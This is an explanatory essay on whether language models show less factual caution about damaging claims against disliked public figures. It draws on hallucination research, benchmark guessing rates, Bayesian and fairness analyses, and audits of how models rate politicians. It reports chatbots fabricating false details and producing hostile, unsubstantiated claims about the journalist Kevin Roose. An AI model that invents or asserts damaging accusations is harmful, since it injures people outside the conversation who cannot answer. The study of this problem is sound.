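# Are language models less careful with the facts when a claim damages a disliked public figure?

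## What does factual caution about a public figure consist of?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give false answers to questions about politicians, executives and celebrities. Factual caution is the care a model takes not to state a false claim or accept one from the user. A damaging claim is a statement of fact that would lower someone's reputation if people believed it, such as an accusation of a crime. A disliked figure is a public figure whom the model's training text or its own ratings mostly portray negatively. The worry is that models are less cautious when a damaging claim concerns a disliked figure. This could happen even if models have no feelings, because their answers depend on the text they learned from, and most of the text about some people is hostile.

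### Why false statements come out fluent

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting each next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, people or other models rate its answers, and developers adjust it further to make the highly rated kind more likely. The resulting model stores patterns, with no separate register of facts. A sentence about a senator's indictment follows the same grammar and newspaper style whether or not the indictment happened.

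A model fabricates when it produces a false statement of fact itself. Such statements are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three wrong titles, each with a wrong year. Nothing in the form of these answers showed that they were false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why answers can be well formed but false. Models can learn recurring regularities such as grammar from the training text, but facts that lack repeated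 support in it lead to unavoidable errors, even if every sentence in the text is true. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and count the model as saying "valid" whenever it gives a statement more than a certain probability. In the simplest version, Kalai and colleagues show that

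$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of false statements the model generates and err<sub>test</sub> is its share of mistakes on the yes-or-no test. |V| and |E| count the possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model and the training text give to the statements the model counts as valid, and it tends to be small after pretraining. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the data hold no pattern to learn from, the test becomes a coin toss, err<sub>test</sub> approaches one half and err approaches one.

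This applies only partly to accusations. "Was the senator convicted?" has one wrong answer instead of 364, so |V|/|E| is large and the inequality guarantees nothing (Kalai and colleagues treat true-or-false questions with separate theorems). The details of an accusation, such as the sum of money or the date of the hearing, are much more like birthdays. Fame helps less with accusations than with basic biography, because thousands of articles repeat a senator's party and home state, while the outcome of a minor ethics complaint may appear in one local story.

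All this applies to the model before post-training, which developers often use to reduce fabrication. Some fabrication remains, partly because most tests score a lucky guess higher than an answer of "I don't know."

### One accusation, two senators

Marit Quillane and Tobin Grask are two invented senators. Quillane is widely admired and Grask is widely disliked. They have served equally long and the press has written about them equally often, which matters because a model is likely to make more mistakes about anyone who is rare in its training text, liked or not. Each faces the same false accusation of diverting money from a veterans' charity into a campaign. Nobody has charged either of them, and no newspaper has reported anything of the kind.

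**Fabricating.** The user asks an open question about what legal trouble the senator has been in. The question doesn't mention the charity, so if the story appears in the answer, the model produced it. A careless answer about Grask gives a year, a court and a sum for a fraud case that never existed. If the model reliably answers the same question about Quillane by saying she has no legal trouble on record, it is less cautious about Grask.

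**Accepting a false premise.** Now the user asks why the senator took the charity's money. A false premise is a falsehood that a question takes for granted, in this case the theft. Because the question asks "why", it invites the model to invent a motive, such as campaign debts or a tight race. A careful reply corrects the premise first. A reply can also accept the premise without inventing a motive. "Grask has never explained the decision" adds hardly any new detail, but it still treats the theft as fact.

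**Hedging.** A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, alleged or unverified, such as "an anonymous post alleges this, and no public record supports it". This time the user pastes in an anonymous blog post that makes the accusation, and asks for a short profile of the senator. The model might hedge for Quillane but write flatly that Grask diverted the money. Hedges are probably the hardest of the four behaviours to judge, because they come in degrees. A writer can also be careful by being vague, for example by writing "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", a contrast Kalai and colleagues draw. Some hedges also do harm. "Grask has long faced questions about charity money" sounds restrained but is false, because the accusation has only ever appeared in one anonymous post.

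**Abstaining.** Finally, the user asks for a yes or no on whether the senator diverted the money. To abstain is to reply "I don't know" or decline to answer. That is a safe reply about either senator, but "I know of no such case" is better, because a fraud case against a sitting senator would have left traces. If a model clears Quillane outright and "cannot comment" on Grask, neither reply is false, but Grask is still left under suspicion. A model that declined every question about every senator would never spread a false accusation, but it would not be very useful.

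A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, as they did with the birthday, so a tester would ask each question many times with each name. The caution gap is the difference in the model's error or hedging rate between comparable damaging claims about disliked and liked figures. The gap may differ across the four behaviours. A model could accept hostile premises about Grask without inventing crimes for anyone, so an experiment on premises cannot show whether there is a gap in fabrication, or vice versa.

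### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes regular, up-to-date figures on whether models fabricate an answer or abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The model gets a factual question with no web search or other tools. It is told to answer only if confident and is warned that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted.

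The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not fully correct:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Leading models differ greatly on it. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "High" and "max" refer to how much the model reasons before it answers.

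| Model | Maker | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

These rates leave out the questions a model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, 79% correct answers and a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). The model was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which makes its guessing rate around 57%. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 48% and wrong on about 2%, and gave no full answer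 to the remaining half, so it guesses far less often than Fable 5.2. Older rates are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and rewriting ambiguous ones.

The figures are only background for the case of the two senators. A model with a guessing rate of 4% could have a wide caution gap, and one at 59% could have none if it guessed as freely about Quillane as about Grask. The questions cover general facts in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis breaks the results down by field, and within software by programming language, but not by whether a wrong answer would damage someone. Every question was designed to have one correct answer, so the test doesn't measure how models handle false premises. It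 also has no grade for hedging, since a reply counts as "not attempted" only if it gives no answer. A chatbot that can search the web may also behave differently from a model working from memory.

### Coldness is not carelessness

A model can describe someone coldly and get every fact right. "Grask is an abrasive politician with few allies and a thin legislative record" is unfriendly and may be unfair, but it doesn't accuse him of a crime. A warm description can still contain the false accusation, as in "Quillane, a tireless public servant, has put the charity affair behind her." Someone who scored only tone would flag the sentence about Grask instead of the one about Quillane. Artificial Analysis has a separate benchmark for how models communicate "rather than whether they are correct".

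A chatbot's answer about a public figure can mix facts with hostility. In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) discuss Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology reporter who in 2023 published an account of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Friends and readers later sent him screenshots of other chatbots' replies to questions such as how they felt about him. The replies often began with basic facts about his work and then turned hostile. Google's Gemini wrote that his focus on sensationalism "can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 ended a long attack with "I hate Kevin Roose".

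Most of this is irrelevant to a test of factual caution. The basic facts were common knowledge, the remark about sensationalism is an opinion, and no record could show "I hate Kevin Roose" to be false. But Llama 3 also accused Roose of manipulating Sydney through flattery, sympathy or threat. That is at least partly a claim about what he did, and a reader could check it against the conversation. Krueger and Osler group it with the other unsubstantiated negative evaluations. This suits their subject because gossip, in their sense, can be true or false and usually involves judging someone absent. A test of factual caution has to assess the checkable part separately.

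Krueger and Osler's account of the harm carries over to false accusations with little change. A damaging falsehood about a third party hurts someone outside the conversation, whereas a chatbot's claim that eating rocks is healthy first endangers the person who asked. The harms they describe include lost job prospects and, for politicians and business leaders, lost public trust. They imagine two film stars whom a chatbot wrongly reports to be having an affair. Directors stay wary of casting them even after the story is discredited, and the actors never learn that they are on a "soft" blacklist. Shame and stigma can follow, and they spread faster and are harder to erase online than through talk among neighbours.

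Krueger and Osler argue from cases and plausible scenarios, without measuring how often such harm occurs, and they set celebrity gossip aside as related but distinct. Public figures have better means of replying than most people, but they can reply only if they know what the chatbot wrote. Roose found out because other people sent him the screenshots.

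## When is believing bad news about a disliked person a bias, and when is it reasonable?

Treating damaging claims about two people with different levels of caution is sometimes reasonable. If a man with two fraud convictions is accused of a third fraud, it makes sense to take the accusation more seriously than the same accusation against someone with a clean record. But this is hard to tell apart from believing the worst of someone because he is unpopular.

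### Reputation as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:4 on guilt mean one chance of guilt to four of innocence, which is a probability of 20%. If G stands for guilt and R for a report of it, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid R)}{P(\text{not }G\mid R)} \;=\; \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(R\mid \text{not }G)}$$

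The left side is the odds after the report, and the middle fraction is the odds before it, called the prior odds. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such a report would appear if the person were guilty with how often it would appear if they were innocent.

Suppose a newspaper accuses two politicians of taking money from a charity. The prior odds of guilt are 1:4 for one, a repeat offender, and 1:99 for the other, who has a clean record. If such a report is three times as likely to appear when the accused is guilty as when they are innocent, it multiplies both odds by 3. The probability of guilt is then about 43% for the repeat offender (odds of 3:4) and about 3% for the other politician (3:99). A name-swap test, which keeps the wording fixed and changes only the person named, would show a large difference here even though the reasoning is good.

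The example works because the record concerns the same kind of conduct as the accusation. Senator Grask has no record. People dislike him, but that is evidence of theft only to the extent that thieves are more disliked than honest politicians. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of politicians who steal from charities are widely disliked, compared with 30% of those who don't. Grask's unpopularity then doubles his odds of being guilty from 1:99 to 2:99, and the newspaper report triples them to 6:99, a probability of a little under 6%. Senator Quillane's popularity lowers her odds, so after the same report her probability is a little under 2%. The gap of four percentage points between them is much smaller than the gap of forty in the first example.

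Unpopularity also affects the likelihood ratio. Disliked politicians have more enemies, and enemies sometimes make things up. If false reports are twice as common about disliked politicians and true ones are equally common, a report about Grask should multiply his odds by 1.5 instead of 3. That brings him to 3:99, the same 3% as the politician with the clean record. Unpopularity can make a politician's guilt more likely and the accusation less trustworthy, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

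A person's reputation can reasonably affect which reports a model accepts and how heavily it hedges them, but it can't justify making up a case. If there is a 20% chance that a repeat offender has stolen from some charity, the chance that a court in Ohio fined him $40,000 for it in 2019 is lower, because every added detail lowers the probability. An invented case has many such details and no report to support them.

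### Believing a claim and stating it

At 43%, the repeat offender is still more likely to be innocent than guilty of this particular theft. Whether to state the accusation as fact depends on the probability and also on the cost of each kind of mistake. Say that a false accusation does nine times as much harm as leaving out a true one. If the accusation has probability p of being true, stating it flatly has an expected cost of 9(1 − p) and withholding it has an expected cost of p. Stating it is the better choice only when

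$$p \;>\; \frac{9}{9+1} \;=\; 90\%$$

Neither accusation meets the threshold. The factor of nine is an assumption, and someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would set the threshold at 50%, but even the accusation against the repeat offender falls short of that. So a model could be right to judge one accusation fourteen times as likely as the other and still be wrong to state either as fact.

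Reputation can still affect the wording. At 43%, a profile might reasonably mention the report and add that no court has ruled on it. At 3%, the writer might leave it out, or mention it only to say that nothing supports it. The accusation against the repeat offender would also need fewer reports to pass the threshold. Four independent reports of the same strength bring the odds that it is true to 81:4, or 95%, while the accusation against the politician with the clean record would need seven. A model that had seen four such reports about each of them could therefore state the accusation against the repeat offender as fact and hedge the other without any bias.

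The model would be biased if it lowered the threshold itself for people its sources dislike, accepting 60% for Grask but requiring 90% for Quillane. A man with a ruined name arguably has less to lose from a false accusation, which would favor a lower threshold, but the harm could just as well be greater, because readers will believe the accusation more readily and fewer people will speak up for him.

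Researchers who study risk scores similarly separate belief from action. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something is, such as a defendant committing another crime. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) separates learning a fair model from making just decisions, partly because this makes it easier to find the source of an unfair result. A chatbot's bad answer about Grask could likewise come from an inflated estimate of his guilt or from a tendency to state doubtful claims, and the answer alone may look the same in both cases.

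### Counting the same coverage twice

Multiplying the prior odds by 3 is correct only if the report adds information that those odds don't already include. Taber and Lodge (2006) point out in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that Bayesian updating requires the prior belief and the new evidence to be independent.

Suppose a local paper prints a thinly sourced story about Grask and the charity, and six other outlets rewrite it without checking anything. A reader who treats the seven articles as independent reports multiplies the odds by 3 seven times. The reader's estimate that the claim is true rises from 1% to 96%, past the threshold for stating it flatly, when the original story should have raised it only to 3%. A rewrite would be new evidence if its editor had checked the story, for example by going through the charity's accounts before printing.

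The same mistake is harder to notice when the story has already shaped the person's reputation. Suppose people came to dislike Grask mainly because of the story. A reader who has forgotten the story but kept the impression might start from odds of 1:4, come across the story again, multiply by 3 and arrive at a probability of 43%. That reader has counted the story twice just by forgetting where the impression came from, without any hostility. A language model could plausibly do the same, because it learns from the story, the rewrites and the angry comments underneath them together.

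### How people judge evidence they don't like

A less innocent explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. In the influential review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes people who want an accurate conclusion from people who want a particular one. The second group tend to use whichever memories and rules favour the answer they prefer. They still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They don't notice that they have used only some of what they know. Someone who wants Grask to be guilty might remember every scandal in his party and forget that his own accounts passed every audit.

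Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic experiment in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe it in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, and rated how well each was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither side's evidence was better overall. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After reading both, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against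 it.

The difference in ratings has held up better than the change in opinions. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014, supporters again preferred the study that found deterrence, by 3.24 points, and opponents preferred the other one, by 2.81. But the 1979 experiment had no control condition, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly gave other participants different amounts of evidence for each side, and their beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they had started on. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that mixed evidence only occasionally turns moderate opinions into extreme ones. The ratings are more relevant to damaging claims, because a hedge is largely a judgement about the quality of the evidence, and a writer who mistakes a weak report for a strong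 one will leave the hedge out.

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of a claim they dislike. Almost any claim has some evidence in its favour and almost any evidence has some flaw, so they can usually justify the answer they want. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) tested this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, using a logic puzzle that most people fail. Forty-four Cornell students filled in a questionnaire and learned whether their "emotional lability", meaning the strength and changeability of their emotions, was high or low. They then had to check a rule about a group of monks and rabbis, for instance that everyone with low lability had died early. Each of four cards represented one person, with lability on one side and early or late death on the other. The students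 saw one side of each card and had to choose which two to turn over to test the rule.

To test the rule that people with low lability die early, students had to turn over the cards marked "low lability" and "late death", because only those could belong to someone who breaks the rule. Most people overlook the second card. Of the students for whom the rule was bad news, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those whose own result the rule didn't link to early death.

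So suspicion made the students better at checking. If the same happens with accusations, a reader who likes Quillane will ask who made the claim and whether any court filing supports it, while a reader who dislikes Grask won't. The sensible remedy is to ask these questions about both of them, rather than close the caution gap by treating Quillane as carelessly as Grask. However, the experiment doesn't show that desire alone caused the improvement. Dawson and colleagues mention earlier research in which people also did better on the puzzle when they simply suspected that the rule was false.

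Taber and Lodge found a similar imbalance in political arguments. In two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 participants, people rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They accepted these without much thought, but spent longer on opposing arguments and tried to rebut them. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they chose like-minded sources as often as 70 to 75% of the time. Opinions grew more extreme, especially among people who had started with the strongest views. The choice of sources matters for the Bayesian argument because a person who mostly reads Grask's critics will have prior odds that reflect the critics' views.

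*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants. It included only studies that gave people closely matched information that either suited or offended their politics. In some of these studies, people judged the same policy with a different party's endorsement, or similar behaviour by a liberal and a conservative, which is close to a name swap. On average, people judged the information more favourably when it suited their politics. The correlation was 0.245, with no real difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). This is a modest effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in people's judgements, but it appeared across many topics and methods.

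### Could prior beliefs explain the same results?

Ditto and colleagues rely on the principle that a judgement shouldn't depend on irrelevant details, but it is hard to decide which details are irrelevant. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common designs in this field. In one, researchers describe identical research methods but vary whether the conclusion is welcome or unwelcome to the reader. In the other, they present identical information but attribute it to either a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs change more than the reader's political motivation. In particular, the new conclusion or source may fit better or worse with what the reader already believes.

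A reader with no wishes either way might think, from earlier reading, that there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder. Suppose this reader also assumes that half of all studies are sound, that sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and that flawed ones get it 50% of the time. A sound study would then report deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and a flawed one with probability 50%. If a study reports deterrence, the reader should therefore think the chance that it is sound is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it reports the opposite, the chance is 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. A reader who started at 20% would get the same two figures in reverse. Two unmotivated readers would thus disagree about which study was better, much as the Stanford students did.

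*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) argues that when a source contradicts what someone knows about a topic, it can be more reasonable to doubt the source than to conclude that most of that knowledge is wrong. A test for motivated reasoning therefore has to account for prior beliefs. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s used such beliefs to explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning then available. Ditto and colleagues concede that such explanations are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely". They tried to make them less plausible by using only studies in which people judged the information itself, instead of just giving their opinion on the topic afterwards. This has limited value, because the readers in the calculation above were also judging the study itself. Baron and Jost objected that the 51 experiments measured rational updating instead of bias, a charge that Ditto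 and colleagues rejected in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019).

Better evidence comes from cases where what people want differs from what they expect. In 2016, some Americans hoped one presidential candidate would win but expected the other to win. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) reports that people gave more weight to information that favoured the result they wanted, whether or not they had expected that result, and that agreement with their expectations had little effect of its own. Differences in prior beliefs can't easily explain that.

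Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for bias by varying the order of information. Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whatever order the information comes in. In their first experiment, people read arguments about real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported each proposal, in varying order. Participants found congenial arguments more persuasive, as in earlier studies, but their party's endorsement influenced them no more when it came before the arguments than when it came after. By this test, party loyalty didn't distort how they read the arguments. In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposal, and it mattered when they learned their side. Among people who learned it only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were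 about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

Wanting a conclusion to be true can therefore distort people's judgement, though many of the best-known experiments don't prove this and the effect depends on the situation. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists how to tell motivated reasoning apart from other causes of bias as an open question. Researchers have since tried similar tests on language models, where it is even less clear what "wanting" would mean.

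Motive matters less for a false statement about Grask than it does in this debate. A reader who has seen only hostile newspapers can reason correctly by Bayes' rule and still badly overestimate the chance that a damaging claim about him is true. An outsider can check whether damaging claims about disliked figures are true as often as the model's confidence implies.

### Two standards of fairness that conflict

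A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often claims turn out to be true. If it gives a large number of accusations a 95% chance of being true, about 95% of them should be. Calibration by groups requires this separately for each group, here for accusations against disliked and liked figures. Another standard of fairness, which seems just as natural, is that a model should be equally likely to state a false accusation as fact whether it concerns Grask or Quillane. The share of false accusations that a model states as fact is its false-positive rate.

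A model usually can't meet both standards at once. Suppose it assesses 1,000 accusations against disliked figures, half of them true, and 1,000 against liked figures, 14% of them true. It scores each accusation as either 95% or 5% likely to be true, and states the 95% ones as fact because they pass the 90% threshold. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Disliked figures | Liked figures |
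|---|---|---|
| True accusations | 500 | 140 |
| False accusations | 500 | 860 |
| Scored 95% and stated as fact | 500 (475 true, 25 false) | 100 (95 true, 5 false) |
| Scored 5% and withheld | 500 (25 true, 475 false) | 900 (45 true, 855 false) |
| Share of false accusations stated | 5% | 0.6% |
| Share of true accusations withheld | 5% | 32% |

A score of 95% and the threshold for accepting an accusation mean the same thing for everyone. Even so, a false accusation is more than eight times as likely to pass the threshold if it concerns a disliked figure, and a far larger share of true accusations against liked figures fail to pass it.

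Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that this is no accident of the numbers. Their version of the second standard looks at average scores: true accusations should have the same average score in both groups, and so should false ones. Let p be the share of accusations in a group that are true, a the average score of the true ones and b the average score of the false ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the group equals p, so

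$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad (1-p)\,b = p\,(1-a)$$

If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The one exception is a model that predicts perfectly, giving every true accusation 100% and every false one 0%, because both sides of the second equation are then zero whatever p is. In the table, false accusations average 9.5% for disliked figures and 5.5% for liked ones.

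*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that a similar conflict affects the scores American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Several common fairness criteria can't all hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. The paper also shows how unequal error rates can harm one group more than another, which is called disparate impact. Calibration likewise doesn't protect the 25 disliked figures in the table who did nothing wrong.

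Equalising the false-positive rates would also do harm. To bring the rate for disliked figures down to 0.6%, the model would have to withhold about 442 of the 500 accusations it now states, which would spare 22 innocent people but hide 420 true accusations. Even if a false accusation counts nine times as much as a missed truth, the harm done (420) would be about twice the harm avoided (about 200). The other way to equalise the rates is to treat liked figures worse, by stating about 40 accusations that the model rates as almost certainly false in order to catch two true ones, which nobody would want. Someone who thinks a false accusation is thirty times as bad as a missed truth might still choose the first option, but would then also want a threshold of about 97% for everyone, and this model would state none of the accusations at that threshold.

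A higher false-positive rate for disliked figures therefore doesn't prove that a model is biased, since it may only reflect a difference in how many of the accusations are true. But good calibration across the whole group doesn't prove that the model is unbiased either, because the group is so mixed. Suppose half of the 1,000 accusations concern repeat offenders, 80% of them true, and half concern politicians who are merely unpopular, 20% of them true. A model that gave every accusation a score of 50% would be calibrated for the group as a whole. For unpopular politicians like Grask, though, its scores would be 30 percentage points too high, because they would also reflect the repeat offenders' record.

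Using the two invented senators avoids much of this conflict because their records are equally clean and the accusation is false against both. If a model stated the accusation as fact about Grask in half of its answers and about Quillane in almost none, Grask's unpopularity could hardly justify a gap that wide. If the senators were real and one had been convicted of fraud, a tester would first have to work out how much of the gap the conviction justified.

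## Do language models rate some public figures lower than others?

Models describe and rate some public figures more negatively than others. Their favourability, meaning how positively they rate or describe a person, differs between left-wing and right-wing politicians and between the leaders of democracies and autocracies. It can also differ for the same person from one language to another. If models portrayed everyone equally well, there would be little reason for the worry about Senator Grask.

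### "Donald is a"

The effect is older than chatbots. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave early language models a first name and let them continue the text. After "Donald", the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 gave "Trump" a 71% probability of being the next word. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the probability was 99%. The researchers also had the model complete "Donald is a" 50 times and ran the results through a sentiment classifier. The average negativity score was 0.55, compared with 0.33 across all the names. The measure was noisy, though, since Alice scored 0.62 and there is no notorious Alice to explain the score.

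Names also affected answers to factual questions. Shwartz and colleagues gave other models short passages about two people, asked a question about each passage, and then swapped the names. With RoBERTa-large, swaps involving the name Hillary changed the answer 35% of the time, compared with 10% for all names. The changed answers weren't necessarily unflattering, so this shows that a famous name can lead a model to give an answer the passage doesn't support, but not that the model rates anyone lower.

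### What chatbots write about people

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that 20 chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of xAI's Grok, wrote more positively on average about public figures on the left than about those on the right. The study covered 290 people, mostly politicians, judges and journalists from the United States and leaders of Western countries. Each model received 15 neutral prompts about each person, such as a request for the most important facts, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each response negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) towards its subject. Six base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, leaned the same way but much less.

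For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to "Tell me about" each of 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that had written it and had it rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more positively than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and environmentalism, and Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

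The two studies disagree about neutrality. In a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado argues that developers should keep models neutral on most questions that divide voters. Buyl and colleagues, whose funders include the Flemish government and the European Research Council, don't call the differences "bias", because they would need a neutral position to measure it from. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), their co-author Tijl De Bie says that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That may be true of tone, but it is less of a problem for factual caution, because whether a court convicted someone, for example, doesn't depend on a political position.

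### The same sentence with 1,319 names

When a model writes freely about two people, the texts may differ simply because the people have done different things. Putting different names into the same sentence avoids this problem. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 sentences from European news articles and put the names of 1,319 politicians into each. They discarded sentences that would make no sense about someone else, such as one about "IMF director Christine Lagarde". Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, then labelled the sentiment towards the politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels.

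The label should depend on the sentence alone. To measure how far it depended on the name, the researchers used

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i)$$

where m is the number of sentences and H(Y<sub>i</sub>) is the entropy, or spread, of the labels that sentence i received across all the names. If every name gets the same label, the entropy is zero. If 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", it is about 0.47 bits. All 42 combinations of model and language had some inconsistency. Politicians of the left and centre tended to get better labels, and those of the right and far right worse ones, especially in English, French and Spanish. Larger models differed more between names than smaller ones from the same family.

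A third of the sentences were positive, a third neutral and a third negative, so a perfect classifier would average zero for everyone. Among individuals, Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. At the positive end, the anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone averaged 0.14 and the former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern 0.12. A model would give Trump roughly his score if it labelled a hundred of the 450 sentences one step too negative.

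Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with a fictional one of the same gender, birth year and country. The labels became more consistent, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the political pattern largely disappeared, which is good evidence that the models were responding to particular people. Some differences remained. Women's names averaged 0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. "Vladimir" was especially common among the lowest-scoring names, which suggests that a real person's reputation can still affect how a model rates an invented name, as happened with "Donald" in GPT-2. Replacing names could help a company that sorts news articles by tone, but not someone who asks a chatbot about Grask, since the answer has to be about him.

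### A harsher view of the same misconduct

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is a larger audit, and one of its tasks is closer to damaging claims. It tests 16 models with publicly available weights on 984 politicians, as well as companies and countries. GPT-5.1 wrote about a thousand sentences for each task. One sentence in the misconduct task says "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" with firms that a policy affected, where X is the politician. The tested model has to classify the concern as a minor lapse, a conflict of interest or something that requires investigation. The other tasks for politicians concern sentiment, leadership and the motives behind a policy.

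For each sentence, the researchers compared a politician's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the politicians' scores on that sentence:

$$\delta = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Trump had the lowest average score across sentences and tasks, at −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi at −0.63. Ardern had the highest, at 0.55, followed by the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny at 0.50. Politicians from the left to the centre averaged 0.040, compared with −0.052 for the right and far right. The researchers reported that this gap appeared in every task, although far-right politicians taken alone scored slightly better than the others on leadership.

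Measuring in standard deviations can make small effects look large. If all the names get nearly the same score on a sentence, the standard deviation is tiny, and a politician can score one standard deviation below average without the model ever changing its answer. Accuracy better shows the practical effect, and it hardly changed for most names. Navalny's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 below average. Hiding the name altogether made no significant difference to accuracy, whereas the 2025 study found slight gains.

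### World leaders in English and Mandarin

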